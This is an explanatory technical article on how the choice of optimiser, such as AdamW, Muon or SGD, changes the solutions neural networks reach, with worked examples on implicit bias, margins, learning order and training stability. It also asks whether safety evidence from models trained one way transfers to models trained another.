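# How changing the optimiser changes what a neural network learns, and why this matters for reliability and safety

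## What does an optimiser do, and what can changing it alter?

An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a neural network during training. The network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes these weights a little at a time until the function gives good outputs. At each step, the optimiser determines how far and in which direction each weight moves. Adam and its variant AdamW have long been the default for large networks, but since 2025 several developers of large language models have switched to a newer rule, Muon, for most of their models' weights.

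Engineers usually choose an optimiser because it is fast or because training with it rarely fails. But two optimisers can train the same network to the same score on the same data and still produce different weights, and the resulting models may respond differently to inputs that nobody tested. The choice therefore interests people who work on the reliability and safety of AI systems. Much of what they know about how trained models behave comes from models produced by one kind of training.

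### The parts of a training run

Most of a network's weights are in matrices. A layer multiplies a list of numbers by a weight matrix and passes the result to the next layer. During training, the computer compares the final output with the desired one and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss is low when it gave a high probability to the token that came next.

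The gradient has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving each weight in the opposite direction to its entry lowers the loss, provided the step is short. The learning rate sets the length of the step. If it is very small, training takes too long, and if it is too large, the step moves the weights beyond the region where the gradient accurately predicts how the loss will change.

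Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would take far too much computation, so each step uses the gradient on a small random batch of examples. These batch gradients are noisy. Momentum smooths out the noise by keeping a running total of recent gradients and stepping in the direction of that total. With a momentum setting of 0.9, each gradient counts for nine tenths as much at every later step, so a gradient that keeps pointing the same way builds up to ten times its size, while random fluctuations partly cancel.

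Developers of large language models repeat this process in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large amount of general text. Fine-tuning then continues from those weights on much smaller and more selective material, to turn the text predictor into an assistant with particular skills and manners. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a model pre-trained on about 27 trillion tokens and then "mid-trained" on another 1.5 trillion from long documents and software projects. Its developers then fine-tuned it on conversations, reasoning problems and coding tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each stage uses an optimiser, which need not be the same one throughout.

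### Three update rules

The simplest rule is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

W ← W − ηG

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". W is a weight matrix, G (a matrix of the same shape) is the gradient of the loss on the current batch, and η is the learning rate. To add momentum, the computer first updates a running total, M ← μM + G, where μ is between 0 and 1, and then uses M in place of G.

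AdamW rescales the step of each weight separately. It keeps one running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient:

M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G

V ← β₂V + (1 − β₂)G²

W ← W − η( M̂ / (√V̂ + ε) + λW )

The squaring, the square root and the division all work entry by entry. β₁ and β₂ set how far back the two averages reach. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. The hats mark a correction for this, which divides M by 1 − β₁ᵗ and V by 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t. ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term, λW, is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. AdamW differs from Adam in applying this shrinkage separately from the gradient rescaling, which is called "decoupling".

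Because of this division, a weight whose gradient is consistently tiny takes steps about as long as a weight whose gradient is consistently huge. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) classes AdamW as a "diagonal" method, meaning that it multiplies each gradient entry by its own factor and does not account for how moving one weight changes the gradient of another.

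Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced a rule that handles each weight matrix as a whole. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as M = USVᵀ. The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, the columns of U are the output directions paired with them, and the diagonal entries of S, the singular values, give the strength of each pairing. Muon accumulates momentum as SGD does, M ← μM + G, decomposes the result and discards the strengths:

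W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Every pairing with a nonzero strength now has a strength of exactly 1, which *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes as the method's aim.

### One step by hand

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the first batch gives a gradient G with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Momentum has not yet built up, and we can ignore weight decay.

Multiplying G by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), which is three times as long in the same direction, while multiplying G by (1, −1) leaves the vector unchanged. For a symmetric matrix like G, these stretching factors, 3 and 1, are the singular values.

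SGD steps along G. For Adam, the corrected averages on the first step are G and G with each entry squared, so dividing each entry by its absolute value leaves only its sign. All four entries are positive, so the step is very nearly a matrix of ones, with a slight difference due to ε. Muon keeps the two directions of G and gives each a strength of 1, which produces the identity matrix, the matrix that leaves any input unchanged.

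| Optimiser | Rows of the step | Singular values | Step applied to input (1, 1) | Step applied to input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 1 | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |
| Adam, first step | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

Each optimiser multiplies its step by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights, so the last two columns give the change in the layer's response, up to that factor and a minus sign. SGD changes the response to (1, 1) three times as much as the response to (1, −1), while Muon changes both equally. Adam leaves the response to (1, −1) unchanged, but only because of the signs in this example. If any single entry of G had the opposite sign, the sign matrix would have two equal singular values, and Adam would also change both responses equally. The ratio between the two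 changes matters more than their absolute sizes, because engineers tune the learning rate for each optimiser, and this scales both changes without altering their ratio.

Real weight matrices have thousands of rows, so an exact decomposition at every step would be too slow. Implementations instead approximate UVᵀ with Newton–Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplication. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a version that first divides the matrix by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). It then makes ten passes, each of which turns every singular value σ into aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. For the first eight passes, a, b and c are 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, which increase small σ quickly. The last two passes use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which settle σ at 1. In the example, the division turns the singular values 3 and 1 into 0.95 and 0.32, and the first pass turns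 these into 0.75 and 0.94, which are much closer together.

Large-scale versions of Muon also rescale the update so that the typical change per weight doesn't depend on the matrix's size. If an update has n rows, m columns and singular values all equal to 1, a typical entry has size 1/√max(n, m), so without rescaling, the weights in bigger matrices would change less. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI multiplies the update by 0.2 × √max(n, m), which brings the typical entry to 0.2, close to what AdamW produces. The team also adds weight decay in the same form as AdamW's.

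### Speed, stability and the solution

Changing the optimiser can have three different effects, which are easy to run together.

Changing the optimiser can alter training speed, meaning the amount of data or computing time a run needs to reach a given loss. Jordan and his co-authors claim that Muon improves sample efficiency by more than 30%. The Kimi Team report that Muon substantially outperformed AdamW in their earlier experiments with the same model size and computing budget, and hence the same amount of data. Both groups have a stake in Muon, and such comparisons are reliable only if the older optimiser was well tuned.

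Changing the optimiser can also affect stability, meaning whether the training run keeps going at all. When the Kimi Team trained a test model of 53 billion weights with plain Muon, its attention logits, the scores a language model uses to weigh earlier tokens against one another, soon passed 1,000. Scores that large usually lead to sudden jumps in the loss and occasionally ruin a run. The team saw the problem less often with AdamW, and they added a clipping step to Muon to contain it.

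The last effect is on the solution, meaning the final weights and the function they compute. Dragutinović and her co-authors trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits. They added a bright pixel to each picture, and its position also identified the digit. Then they tested the networks on pictures in which the pixel's position indicated the wrong digit. The network trained with SGD relied more often on the digit's shape, and the one trained with Muon more often on the pixel. Both were trained on identical data, so the data cannot explain the difference. When the pixel was bright enough, however, the network trained with Muon did better on this test than the one trained with SGD. The experiment is small, and it mainly compares Muon with SGD, whereas developers of language models are moving to Muon from AdamW.

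Optimisation theory has traditionally focused on speed. In a convex problem, the loss is shaped like a single bowl and every sound method reaches the bottom, so the only question is how quickly. A neural network's loss landscape has many low points. Different optimisers take different routes through it and can settle in different places, a tendency known as implicit bias. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers applied the bowl picture to neural networks because training worked so well in practice, and kept judging optimisers by how quickly they converge. Theirs is a position paper, and they describe its experiments as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to method.

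A single change often has several of these effects at once, which complicates comparisons. If two runs stop after the same number of tokens, the faster optimiser will have reached a lower loss, and any difference in behaviour may come from the lower loss alone. To isolate an effect on the solution, an experimenter has to compare models at equal loss.

Replacing AdamW with Muon is a large modification. Smaller ones count too:

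- the update rule, including the choice of which weights it applies to
- the learning-rate schedule, meaning how the learning rate rises at the start of a run and falls towards its end
- the batch size, which governs how noisy each gradient is
- clipping, a cap on the size of gradients, updates or weights
- weight decay
- numerical precision, meaning how many digits the hardware keeps and how it rounds and orders its sums

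Seemingly minor implementation details can matter a good deal. The GLM-5 team first applied Muon to whole matrices that each serve many attention heads (parallel units of a layer that each look up earlier tokens in their own way). They then split the matrices into one block per head and orthogonalised each block separately. The score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 33.5 to 36.7, and the score on RACE, a reading test, rose from 77.8 to 79.9. The score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 46.2 to 45.0. Differences of a point or two may be chance, but the team judged the gain large enough to keep the change.

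During reinforcement learning, one component of GLM-5 selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for each token. When this selection used fast routines that did not always return the same result for the same input, performance collapsed after only a few steps. A slightly slower routine with repeatable results fixed the problem. The routine is part of the model, not the optimiser, so this is more an analogy than an example, but it illustrates how small a change can disrupt training.

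### Muon in large models, and the safety concern

At least three developers of very large models confirm in their technical reports that they train with Muon. Kimi K2, released in 2025, has 1.04 trillion weights and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights and takes its Muon recipe, with the change to the attention heads, from its predecessor GLM-4.5. The larger of the two DeepSeek-V4 models has 1.6 trillion weights and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. Dragutinović and colleagues can cite only speculation about the use of Muon for language models elsewhere in industry.

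However, "trained with Muon" can refer to different recipes. DeepSeek-AI keep AdamW for the table that turns tokens into numbers, the output layer that predicts the next token and several small groups of weights. They also normalise the inputs to the attention scores, so they do not need the Kimi Team's clipping step. The three developers also orthogonalise in different ways. A finding about one Muon-trained model is therefore weak evidence about another.

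DeepSeek-AI says it switched from AdamW to Muon for faster convergence and steadier training. The Kimi Team says it wanted the model to learn more from each token, because good text is running short. Switching is also easy. Jordan and his co-authors advise anyone replacing a well-tuned AdamW to retune only Muon's learning rate. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, includes Muon with an option that lets users keep the learning rate and weight decay they tuned for AdamW.

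Suppose a laboratory has spent years testing models trained with one recipe. Its staff know roughly which harmful requests the models refuse, how well the refusals survive further fine-tuning, and which internal signals tend to precede bad behaviour. Then the laboratory changes the optimiser and reaches the same loss in less time, with equally good benchmark scores. The earlier evidence all comes from models trained with the old recipe, and it may not apply to models trained with the new one. Because Adam and AdamW were the default for so long, most published findings about the behaviour of language models probably come from models trained with them and have the same limitation.

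Changing the optimiser is a concern only to the extent that it shifts behaviour consistently, by more than chance does, and in ways the usual tests do not measure. A model trained with a new optimiser still learns from the same data and usually goes through the same safety training, and even rerunning the old recipe with a different random starting point would give different weights. If the new optimiser adds no more variation than such a rerun, switching to it calls for no more caution than training the model again.

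## Why can two optimisers reach the same loss with different models?

On a convex problem with a single minimum, the choice of optimiser affects only how quickly training reaches it. If a model has one weight w and the loss is (w − 3)², every optimiser that works ends at w = 3.

A large neural network usually has more weights than its training data can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, note that most of these settings would do badly on new data, and that training works in practice because gradient descent tends towards one that does well. This tendency, called implicit bias, requires no extra term in the loss.

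### Two weights and one training example

The smallest case is a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example has the input (1, 2) and the target 5, and the loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². This loss is still convex, but it reaches its minimum of zero at every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

The gradient is the current error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, multiplied by (1, 2). Gradient descent (SGD with all the training data in every batch) therefore moves w₂ twice as far as w₁ at each step, whatever the learning rate. Starting from (0, 0), it passes only through points of the form (t, 2t) and meets the line at (1, 2). Sign descent keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves both weights equally far. It passes through points of the form (t, t) and meets the line where 3t = 5, at (5/3, 5/3). Its learning rate has to shrink during training, or it will step back and forth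 across the line.

Adam takes the same path as sign descent here if its constant ε is negligible. The second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, but Adam divides each weight's running average gradient by the square root of its running average squared gradient, which cancels the factor of two. Adding momentum to gradient descent doesn't change where it ends, because a sum of gradients along (1, 2) also lies along (1, 2).

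Both end points have zero loss, but on the new input (2, −1) the model from gradient descent predicts 2·1 − 1·2 = 0, and the model from sign descent predicts 2·(5/3) − 5/3 = 5/3. The training data give no reason to prefer either prediction, because the new input is at right angles to the training input. Every zero-loss setting has the form (1, 2) + c(2, −1) for some number c, and its prediction on the new input is 5c, which can be any number. Gradient descent arrives at c = 0 and sign descent at c = 1/3.

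The initial weights also affect which solution training reaches. Gradient descent from (2, −1) instead of (0, 0) ends at (3, 1), which also has zero loss and predicts 5 on the new input. In this example, changing the initial weights moves the prediction further than changing the optimiser does.

### What each optimiser keeps small

Of all the points on the line, (1, 2) is the closest to zero. Soudry and colleagues describe a general rule that, with a squared loss and more weights than data, gradient descent starting at zero converges to the solution with the smallest L2 norm. A norm measures the size of a list or matrix of numbers as a single number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. The point (5/3, 5/3) has a larger L2 norm than (1, 2) (2.36 against 2.24), but it has the smallest L∞ norm of any point on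 the line (1.67, against 2 for (1, 2)).

The pattern comes from how each optimiser limits its steps. Among all steps up to a certain size, an optimiser can take the one that should lower the loss most, according to the gradient. Which step that is depends on the norm used to measure size. With the L2 norm, the best step points directly against the gradient. With the L∞ norm, every entry moves by the full permitted amount, which is sign descent. *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw, 2026) derives Muon in the same way from the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Every singular value of the step then equals the limit, which gives UVᵀ.

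The gradient matrix from the worked step in the previous section, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), illustrates all three differences. Suppose a 2 × 2 weight matrix starts at zero and must satisfy one condition, 2w₁₁ + w₁₂ + w₂₁ + 2w₂₂ = 10. Every gradient is a multiple of that gradient matrix, so each optimiser repeats its earlier step until the left-hand side reaches 10.

| Optimiser | Rows of the final weights | L2 norm | L∞ norm | Spectral norm |
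|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3.16 | 2 | 3 |
| Sign descent or Adam | (1.67, 1.67) and (1.67, 1.67) | 3.33 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Muon | (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5) | 3.54 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

All three matrices have zero loss, and each has the smallest value, among zero-loss matrices, of the norm that limits its optimiser's steps. This happens because the gradient never changes direction here. With several training examples, the gradient changes direction, and sign descent and Muon may not reach the solution that is smallest in their own norms.

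Muon differs from gradient descent only when the gradient has more than one non-zero singular value. If we write the two weights of the first example as a matrix with one row, orthogonalising the gradient only rescales it, so Muon ends at (1, 2), as gradient descent does.

### Margins in classification

Theorists have proved results for classification that cover whole data sets. Suppose each training input xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and a linear classifier assigns the label by the sign of w·x, the sum of each weight times its input. The data are linearly separable if some w classifies every example correctly. The usual logistic loss for an example is log(1 + e^(−u)), with u = yᵢ(w·xᵢ). Once w classifies every example correctly, making it longer always lowers this loss, so no finite w is best. The weights grow without limit, and only their direction converges.

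That direction determines every prediction. If the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions label the training data correctly, and the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that some of them generalise well and others do not. Theorists compare these directions by their margin, which is the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) over the training set divided by the norm of w. When the margin is large, even the closest training example is far from the boundary. The choice of norm changes which direction has the largest margin.

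Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent tends to the direction with the largest L2 margin. As the weights grow, the loss on each example shrinks exponentially, but it shrinks most slowly for the examples nearest the boundary. Those few examples eventually supply almost all of the gradient, so the direction of the weights becomes a combination of them. The result holds from any starting point if the learning rate is small enough, whereas with the squared loss the starting point affects the final solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the largest margin and the smallest norm as counterparts, since each singles out one predictor among infinitely many with zero training error.

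*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam converges to the largest L∞ margin instead. Two training examples are enough to show the difference. Suppose (1, 2) has the label +1 and (−1, −2) has the label −1. The direction (1, 2) gives the largest L2 margin, and (1, 1) gives the largest L∞ margin. Both classify the training data perfectly. For the new input (3, −2), the first gives 3 − 4 = −1 and the second gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the two classifiers assign opposite labels.

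With more than two classes, the weights form a matrix with one row per class. The margin is then the smallest amount by which the correct class's score exceeds any other, again divided by a norm. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) extends the theory to this case. For Muon and for spectral descent, a simplified Muon without momentum, this norm is the spectral norm.

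These theorems describe the limit of endless training, which training can take a very long time to approach. For gradient descent on almost every data set, the distance to the final direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, so a thousand steps become a million, and halving it again takes a million million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors.

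Adam's result also depends on its small constant ε. Gradients shrink as the loss falls, and once they are much smaller than ε, Adam's update divides every entry by roughly the same constant. Adam then behaves like gradient descent and eventually tends to the largest L2 margin. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this takes when the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/tᵃ. For a between 1/3 and 1, the steps start to resemble those of gradient descent after on the order of (log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)) iterations. The classifier's direction takes far longer to change, because the weights are already large by then and later steps add to them only slowly. Reaching a given L2 margin (one that no classifier with the largest L∞ margin attains) takes a number of iterations that grows as a power of 1/ε.

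With a = 1/2 and PyTorch's default ε of 10⁻⁸, the first expression is about 340, up to a constant factor. The second is 10¹⁶ raised to a constant power that the theory does not determine. Unless that power is very small, the L∞ result better describes training runs of practical length.

Batch size can change the outcome too. The Adam theorem assumes that every step uses all the training data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) analyses Adam with one example per step and constructs data sets on which Adam converges to the largest L2 margin, as gradient descent does. On other data sets, the norm used to measure the margin depends on the data. Signum, which steps along the sign of the momentum, converges to the largest L∞ margin at any batch size. Adam's implicit bias therefore depends on its settings and the data.

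### How much carries over to deep networks

Part of the theory extends to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *Position* (2026) cites Lyu and Li, who trained small networks on handwritten digits and photographs and found that a smoothed version of the margin kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data.

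The conclusion is weaker for these networks than for linear classifiers, though. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorems show only that training tends to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a largest margin. There may be many such points, and we cannot tell from the theorems which input features the network uses at any of them. Common components of modern networks, such as bias terms and connections that add a layer's input to its output, also generally break the homogeneity.

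Language models are even further from meeting the assumptions. The preceding words often don't determine the next one, so no model can predict text perfectly and the training loss does not approach zero. Pre-training also stops long before the model nears any limit it would reach with endless training. And developers who use Muon train some of the weights with AdamW. Crawshaw shows that combining Muon with Adam is a form of steepest descent, but in a composite norm. This norm takes the largest of several sizes, one for each weight matrix and one for the remaining weights, so a theorem about a single matrix in the spectral norm does not cover the combination.

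The margin theorems show that optimisers can reach the same training loss but arrive at different, predictable solutions, though the theorems do not predict which solution a large model will reach.

### The order in which a network learns

The other main line of theory describes the course of training rather than its limit. It uses deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear operation between them. With two layers, such a network computes VUx, so it can represent only linear functions of x, each given by a single matrix W = VU. As in nonlinear networks, each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights, but the training equations are simple enough to solve exactly.

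Dragutinović and colleagues give the solutions for gradient flow (gradient descent with vanishingly small steps) and its spectral descent equivalent, drawing largely on earlier work. They assume a squared loss on the full data set, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and initial weights that are almost zero.

The calculation starts with the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. Its singular value decomposition splits the task into components. Each component pairs an input direction with an output direction and has a strength s, and a fully trained network reproduces every component at strength s. Like Dragutinović and colleagues, we assume that the initial weights line up with these directions. The components then do not interfere, so we can follow each one separately. For one component, let u be its weight in the first layer and v its weight in the second. The network's current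 strength for that component is σ = uv.

Under gradient flow, u grows at the rate v(s − σ) and v at the rate u(s − σ). Each layer's growth is multiplied by the other layer's weight, and both weights start close to zero, so almost nothing happens at first. Starting from u = v, the two equations combine into

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

While σ is tiny, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, so the time needed to learn a component is roughly proportional to 1/s. Strong components grow large while weak ones are still negligible. After the network learns one component and before it learns the next, the loss hardly falls because the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still go lower.

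Spectral descent ignores the size of each component's gradient and raises u and v at the same constant rate for every unfinished component. So u = v = t and σ = t² until σ reaches s, which takes time √s. All components grow together without plateaus, and the weakest finishes first because its s is the smallest.

Take two components with s = 4 and s = 1. The rule for gradient flow gives times in the ratio of 1/4 to 1, so the strong component comes first. The rule for spectral descent gives √4 = 2 and √1 = 1, so the weak one comes first. Solving the gradient flow equation from a starting strength of 0.001 gives actual times:

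| | Time to learn s = 4 | Time to learn s = 1 | Finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow (to 99% of s) | 1.61 | 5.75 | The strong component |
| Spectral descent | 2 | 1 | The weak component |

Times can be compared only within a row, because the learning rate sets each method's unit of time. Gradient flow has almost finished learning the strong component at t = 1.61, when the weak one is at about 2% of its final value. Spectral descent finishes learning the weak component at t = 1, when the strong one has also reached a strength of 1, a quarter of its final value.

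In this setting, both methods end at the same W, so they produce the same function if training runs to completion. If training stops earlier, the functions differ even at equal loss, so a developer who looked only at the loss could not tell them apart. At t = 1.61, the gradient flow network has strengths of 3.96 and 0.02, and half the sum of its squared errors is 0.48. Spectral descent reaches the same error at t = 1.74, with strengths of 3.02 and 1. The gradient flow network has learned the strong component almost perfectly and almost none of the weak one, while the spectral descent network has learned the weak component fully but underestimates the strong one.

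The tendency to learn strong or simple patterns first is called simplicity bias. When a task has several complete solutions, the order of learning can affect which one the network reaches. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations that share one hidden layer. Each source represents the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network has to map each number to a fixed output. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination.

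Both SGD and spectral descent fitted the training combinations perfectly. The SGD network also gave correct answers on unseen combinations, whereas the spectral descent network had in effect memorised each training combination separately. A component that many combinations share receives gradient from all of them, so under SGD it grows fastest and the network comes to rely on it. Spectral descent orthogonalises the update, which removes that advantage. The task is artificial, and the experimenters chose it because they expected from the theory that spectral descent would fail on it. The result therefore shows only that the order in which a network learns can determine which solution it reaches.

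A similar contrast appears in the same group's analysis of a simplified attention layer, where attention heads develop one at a time under gradient flow but all together under spectral descent. The theorem again requires a very small initialisation and conveniently aligned weights.

### Simplicity bias in nonlinear networks

The evidence on SGD in ordinary networks is older. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on two-way tasks, such as telling animals from objects, and found that a linear classifier could account for nearly all of a network's success early in training. At the end of this first phase on one photograph task, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels, compared with 31% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The networks later learned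 more complex functions but kept what they had learned first. The study did not compare optimisers, so its results establish that SGD has a simplicity bias but not that other optimisers lack one.

Vasudeva and colleagues compared optimisers in a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Their artificial data have one class in a single cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary between the classes is bent. They proved that under gradient flow all the hidden units line up with the horizontal axis, so the boundary is straight and the network's output doesn't depend on height. Under sign descent, which is Adam with its averaging switched off, some units point diagonally upwards and others diagonally downwards, so the boundary is bent.

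This happens because, as in the two-weight example, the gradient has a large horizontal entry and a small vertical one, and taking signs makes them equal in size. Vasudeva and colleagues also proved that, for a range of cluster shapes, a bent boundary like this makes fewer errors on new data than the straight one. Their proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss, but they found the same contrast in experiments without those assumptions.

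Simplicity bias helped in the routing task but hurt here. The effect depends on whether the strong, simple pattern in the training data is also the one that matters when the model is used. Experiments on spurious features test this more directly.

### Do the end points lie in different regions?

We can write down the end points in small examples, but researchers have to sample them for real networks. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks on handwritten digits with SGD and with L-BFGS. L-BFGS uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss, then uses that estimate to choose the direction of each step. The version in this study also searched along that direction for the best step length. They ran each combination of network and optimiser from 75 random starts and kept the 48 runs with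 the lowest training loss.

Yu and Morozov then measured the barriers between solutions. They took 300 random pairs of solutions from the same optimiser, used an algorithm to find a low-loss path between the two sets of weights in each pair, and recorded the highest loss along it. In three of the four networks, the barriers were lower between SGD solutions than between L-BFGS solutions. The exception was the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. L-BFGS weights were also more spread out. In the recurrent network, which reads each image in 28 steps, their standard deviation was 0.73, compared with 0.32 for SGD. When they projected all the solutions onto two axes, the L-BFGS and SGD solutions formed separate clusters.

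This is evidence that the optimisers end in different regions, but it is weaker than the clusters suggest. The study did not measure the barrier between the SGD and L-BFGS solutions, because no path ran from one group to the other. The two optimisers also reached different training losses. L-BFGS reached much lower ones and overfitted in three of the networks. For the projection, Yu and Morozov used the L-BFGS weights with the lowest training loss but the SGD weights that did best on test images. When they used the weights with the best test loss for both optimisers, the separation nearly disappeared in two of the four networks and persisted in the other two. The original separation mainly reflected the greater length of the L-BFGS weight vectors, and it vanished under a standard linear projection. Yu and Morozov interpret the lower barriers as a sign that SGD finds flatter regions, but they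 did not measure curvature directly.

### Different weights, same behaviour

Two models can be clearly separated in weight space and still behave identically. Consider a network with two hidden units. The first has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the second has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1. Swapping the units, along with their weights, changes all four numbers and moves the network a distance of 3.16 in weight space, but the output stays the same for every input because it is a sum over the units. A hidden layer of 50 units, as in Yu and Morozov's simplest network, can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ equivalent ways. With ReLU units, we can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the function.

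Networks trained from different random starts will generally have their units in a different order. Yu and Morozov describe no step that matches units before drawing a path between networks, so some of the distance and barriers they measured may come from this difference in order alone. This affects both optimisers, though not necessarily equally, because swapping units moves a network further when its weights are larger, and the L-BFGS weights were larger.

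Conversely, models with similar weights can behave differently. The two solutions to w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 are only 0.75 apart. They agree exactly on every multiple of the training input (1, 2), so a user with only such inputs could not tell which optimiser had trained the model. On (2, −1) they differ by 5/3, and on (20, −10) by almost 17. The gap depends on how far the new input is from what the training data covered, and a researcher can measure it only by running both models on such inputs.

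## When does training become unstable, and do the remedies change the result?

A training run can only end at a point where its steps are stable, which depends on the learning rate and on how strongly the loss curves there. Changing the learning rate therefore changes which solutions a run can reach, even with the same network and data.

### The limit on a quadratic

Close to a minimum, the loss along any one direction is roughly a parabola, ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

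w ← w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. If ηh is below 1, the error shrinks steadily. If ηh is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. If ηh is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last and the error grows without limit. Gradient descent therefore settles only where the curvature is below 2/η.

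A learning rate of 0.01 gives a curvature limit of 200, and 0.02 gives a limit of 100. At a minimum with curvature 150, each step multiplies the error by −0.5 at the lower rate and by −2 at the higher rate. After ten steps, the error has shrunk about a thousandfold at the lower rate and grown about a thousandfold at the higher rate.

A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature, and its largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. Too much curvature in a single direction is enough to make training unstable, so the limit applies to the sharpness. For SGD with momentum, the same kind of calculation gives a limit of 2(1 + μ)/η, which is 3.8/η for μ = 0.9.

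### A spike in a model with two weights

Real losses are only approximately quadratic, so an unstable run need not diverge. For instance, a model that predicts uvx, trained on a single example whose input and target are both 1, has loss ½(uv − 1)². Every pair of weights with uv = 1 has zero loss and gives the same function, but the sharpness there is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 150 at (12.25, 0.0816).

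Suppose two runs of gradient descent start beside the sharp minimum, at (12.25, 0.09):

| Learning rate | Limit on sharpness | Highest loss during the run | Final weights | Final sharpness | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.005 | (12.25, 0.08) | 150 | x |
| 0.02 | 100 | 854 | (3.51, 0.28) | 12.4 | x |

With the larger learning rate, the error roughly doubles and changes sign at each step, and the loss climbs from 0.005 to 854 in nine steps. The loss then falls sharply, because large errors bring the two weights closer in size. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(uv − 1)², which is almost exactly 1 while the error is small but 0.32 at the peak. The weights then approach a minimum flat enough for training to converge.

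This is a loss spike, a sudden rise in training loss. It permanently changed the weights but not the function the model computes, because all of this model's minima compute the same function. A large network has minima that compute different functions, so a spike could also change its function.

### The edge of stability

The sharpness in the two-weight run started above the limit, but real networks tend to reach the limit during training. Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that sharpness rose during gradient descent until it reached 2/η. It then hovered around that value while the loss fluctuated over short periods and fell over long ones. Training did not diverge, stall, or jump to a flatter region and stay there, which were the other outcomes they considered.

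When Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new, higher limit. They compare this to constrained optimisation, in which gradient descent lowers the loss while the learning rate caps the sharpness.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that a network's sharpness at the end of training is often only slightly below 2/η. Simple models such as matrix factorisation often finish much further below it. For example, uvx, the smallest case of matrix factorisation, finishes at 12.4 in the table. Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function that does finish near 2/η and proved why.

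The learning rate therefore limits how sharp a solution training can reach, as well as setting the speed. Halving it doubles the sharpness limit, and these experiments suggest that sharpness will then increase. A schedule that lowers the learning rate towards the end of a run likewise allows sharper solutions at that stage. However, the experiments used gradient descent on the full training set. Language models train on small random batches, and the noise in the gradients makes 2/η a rough guide to the limit.

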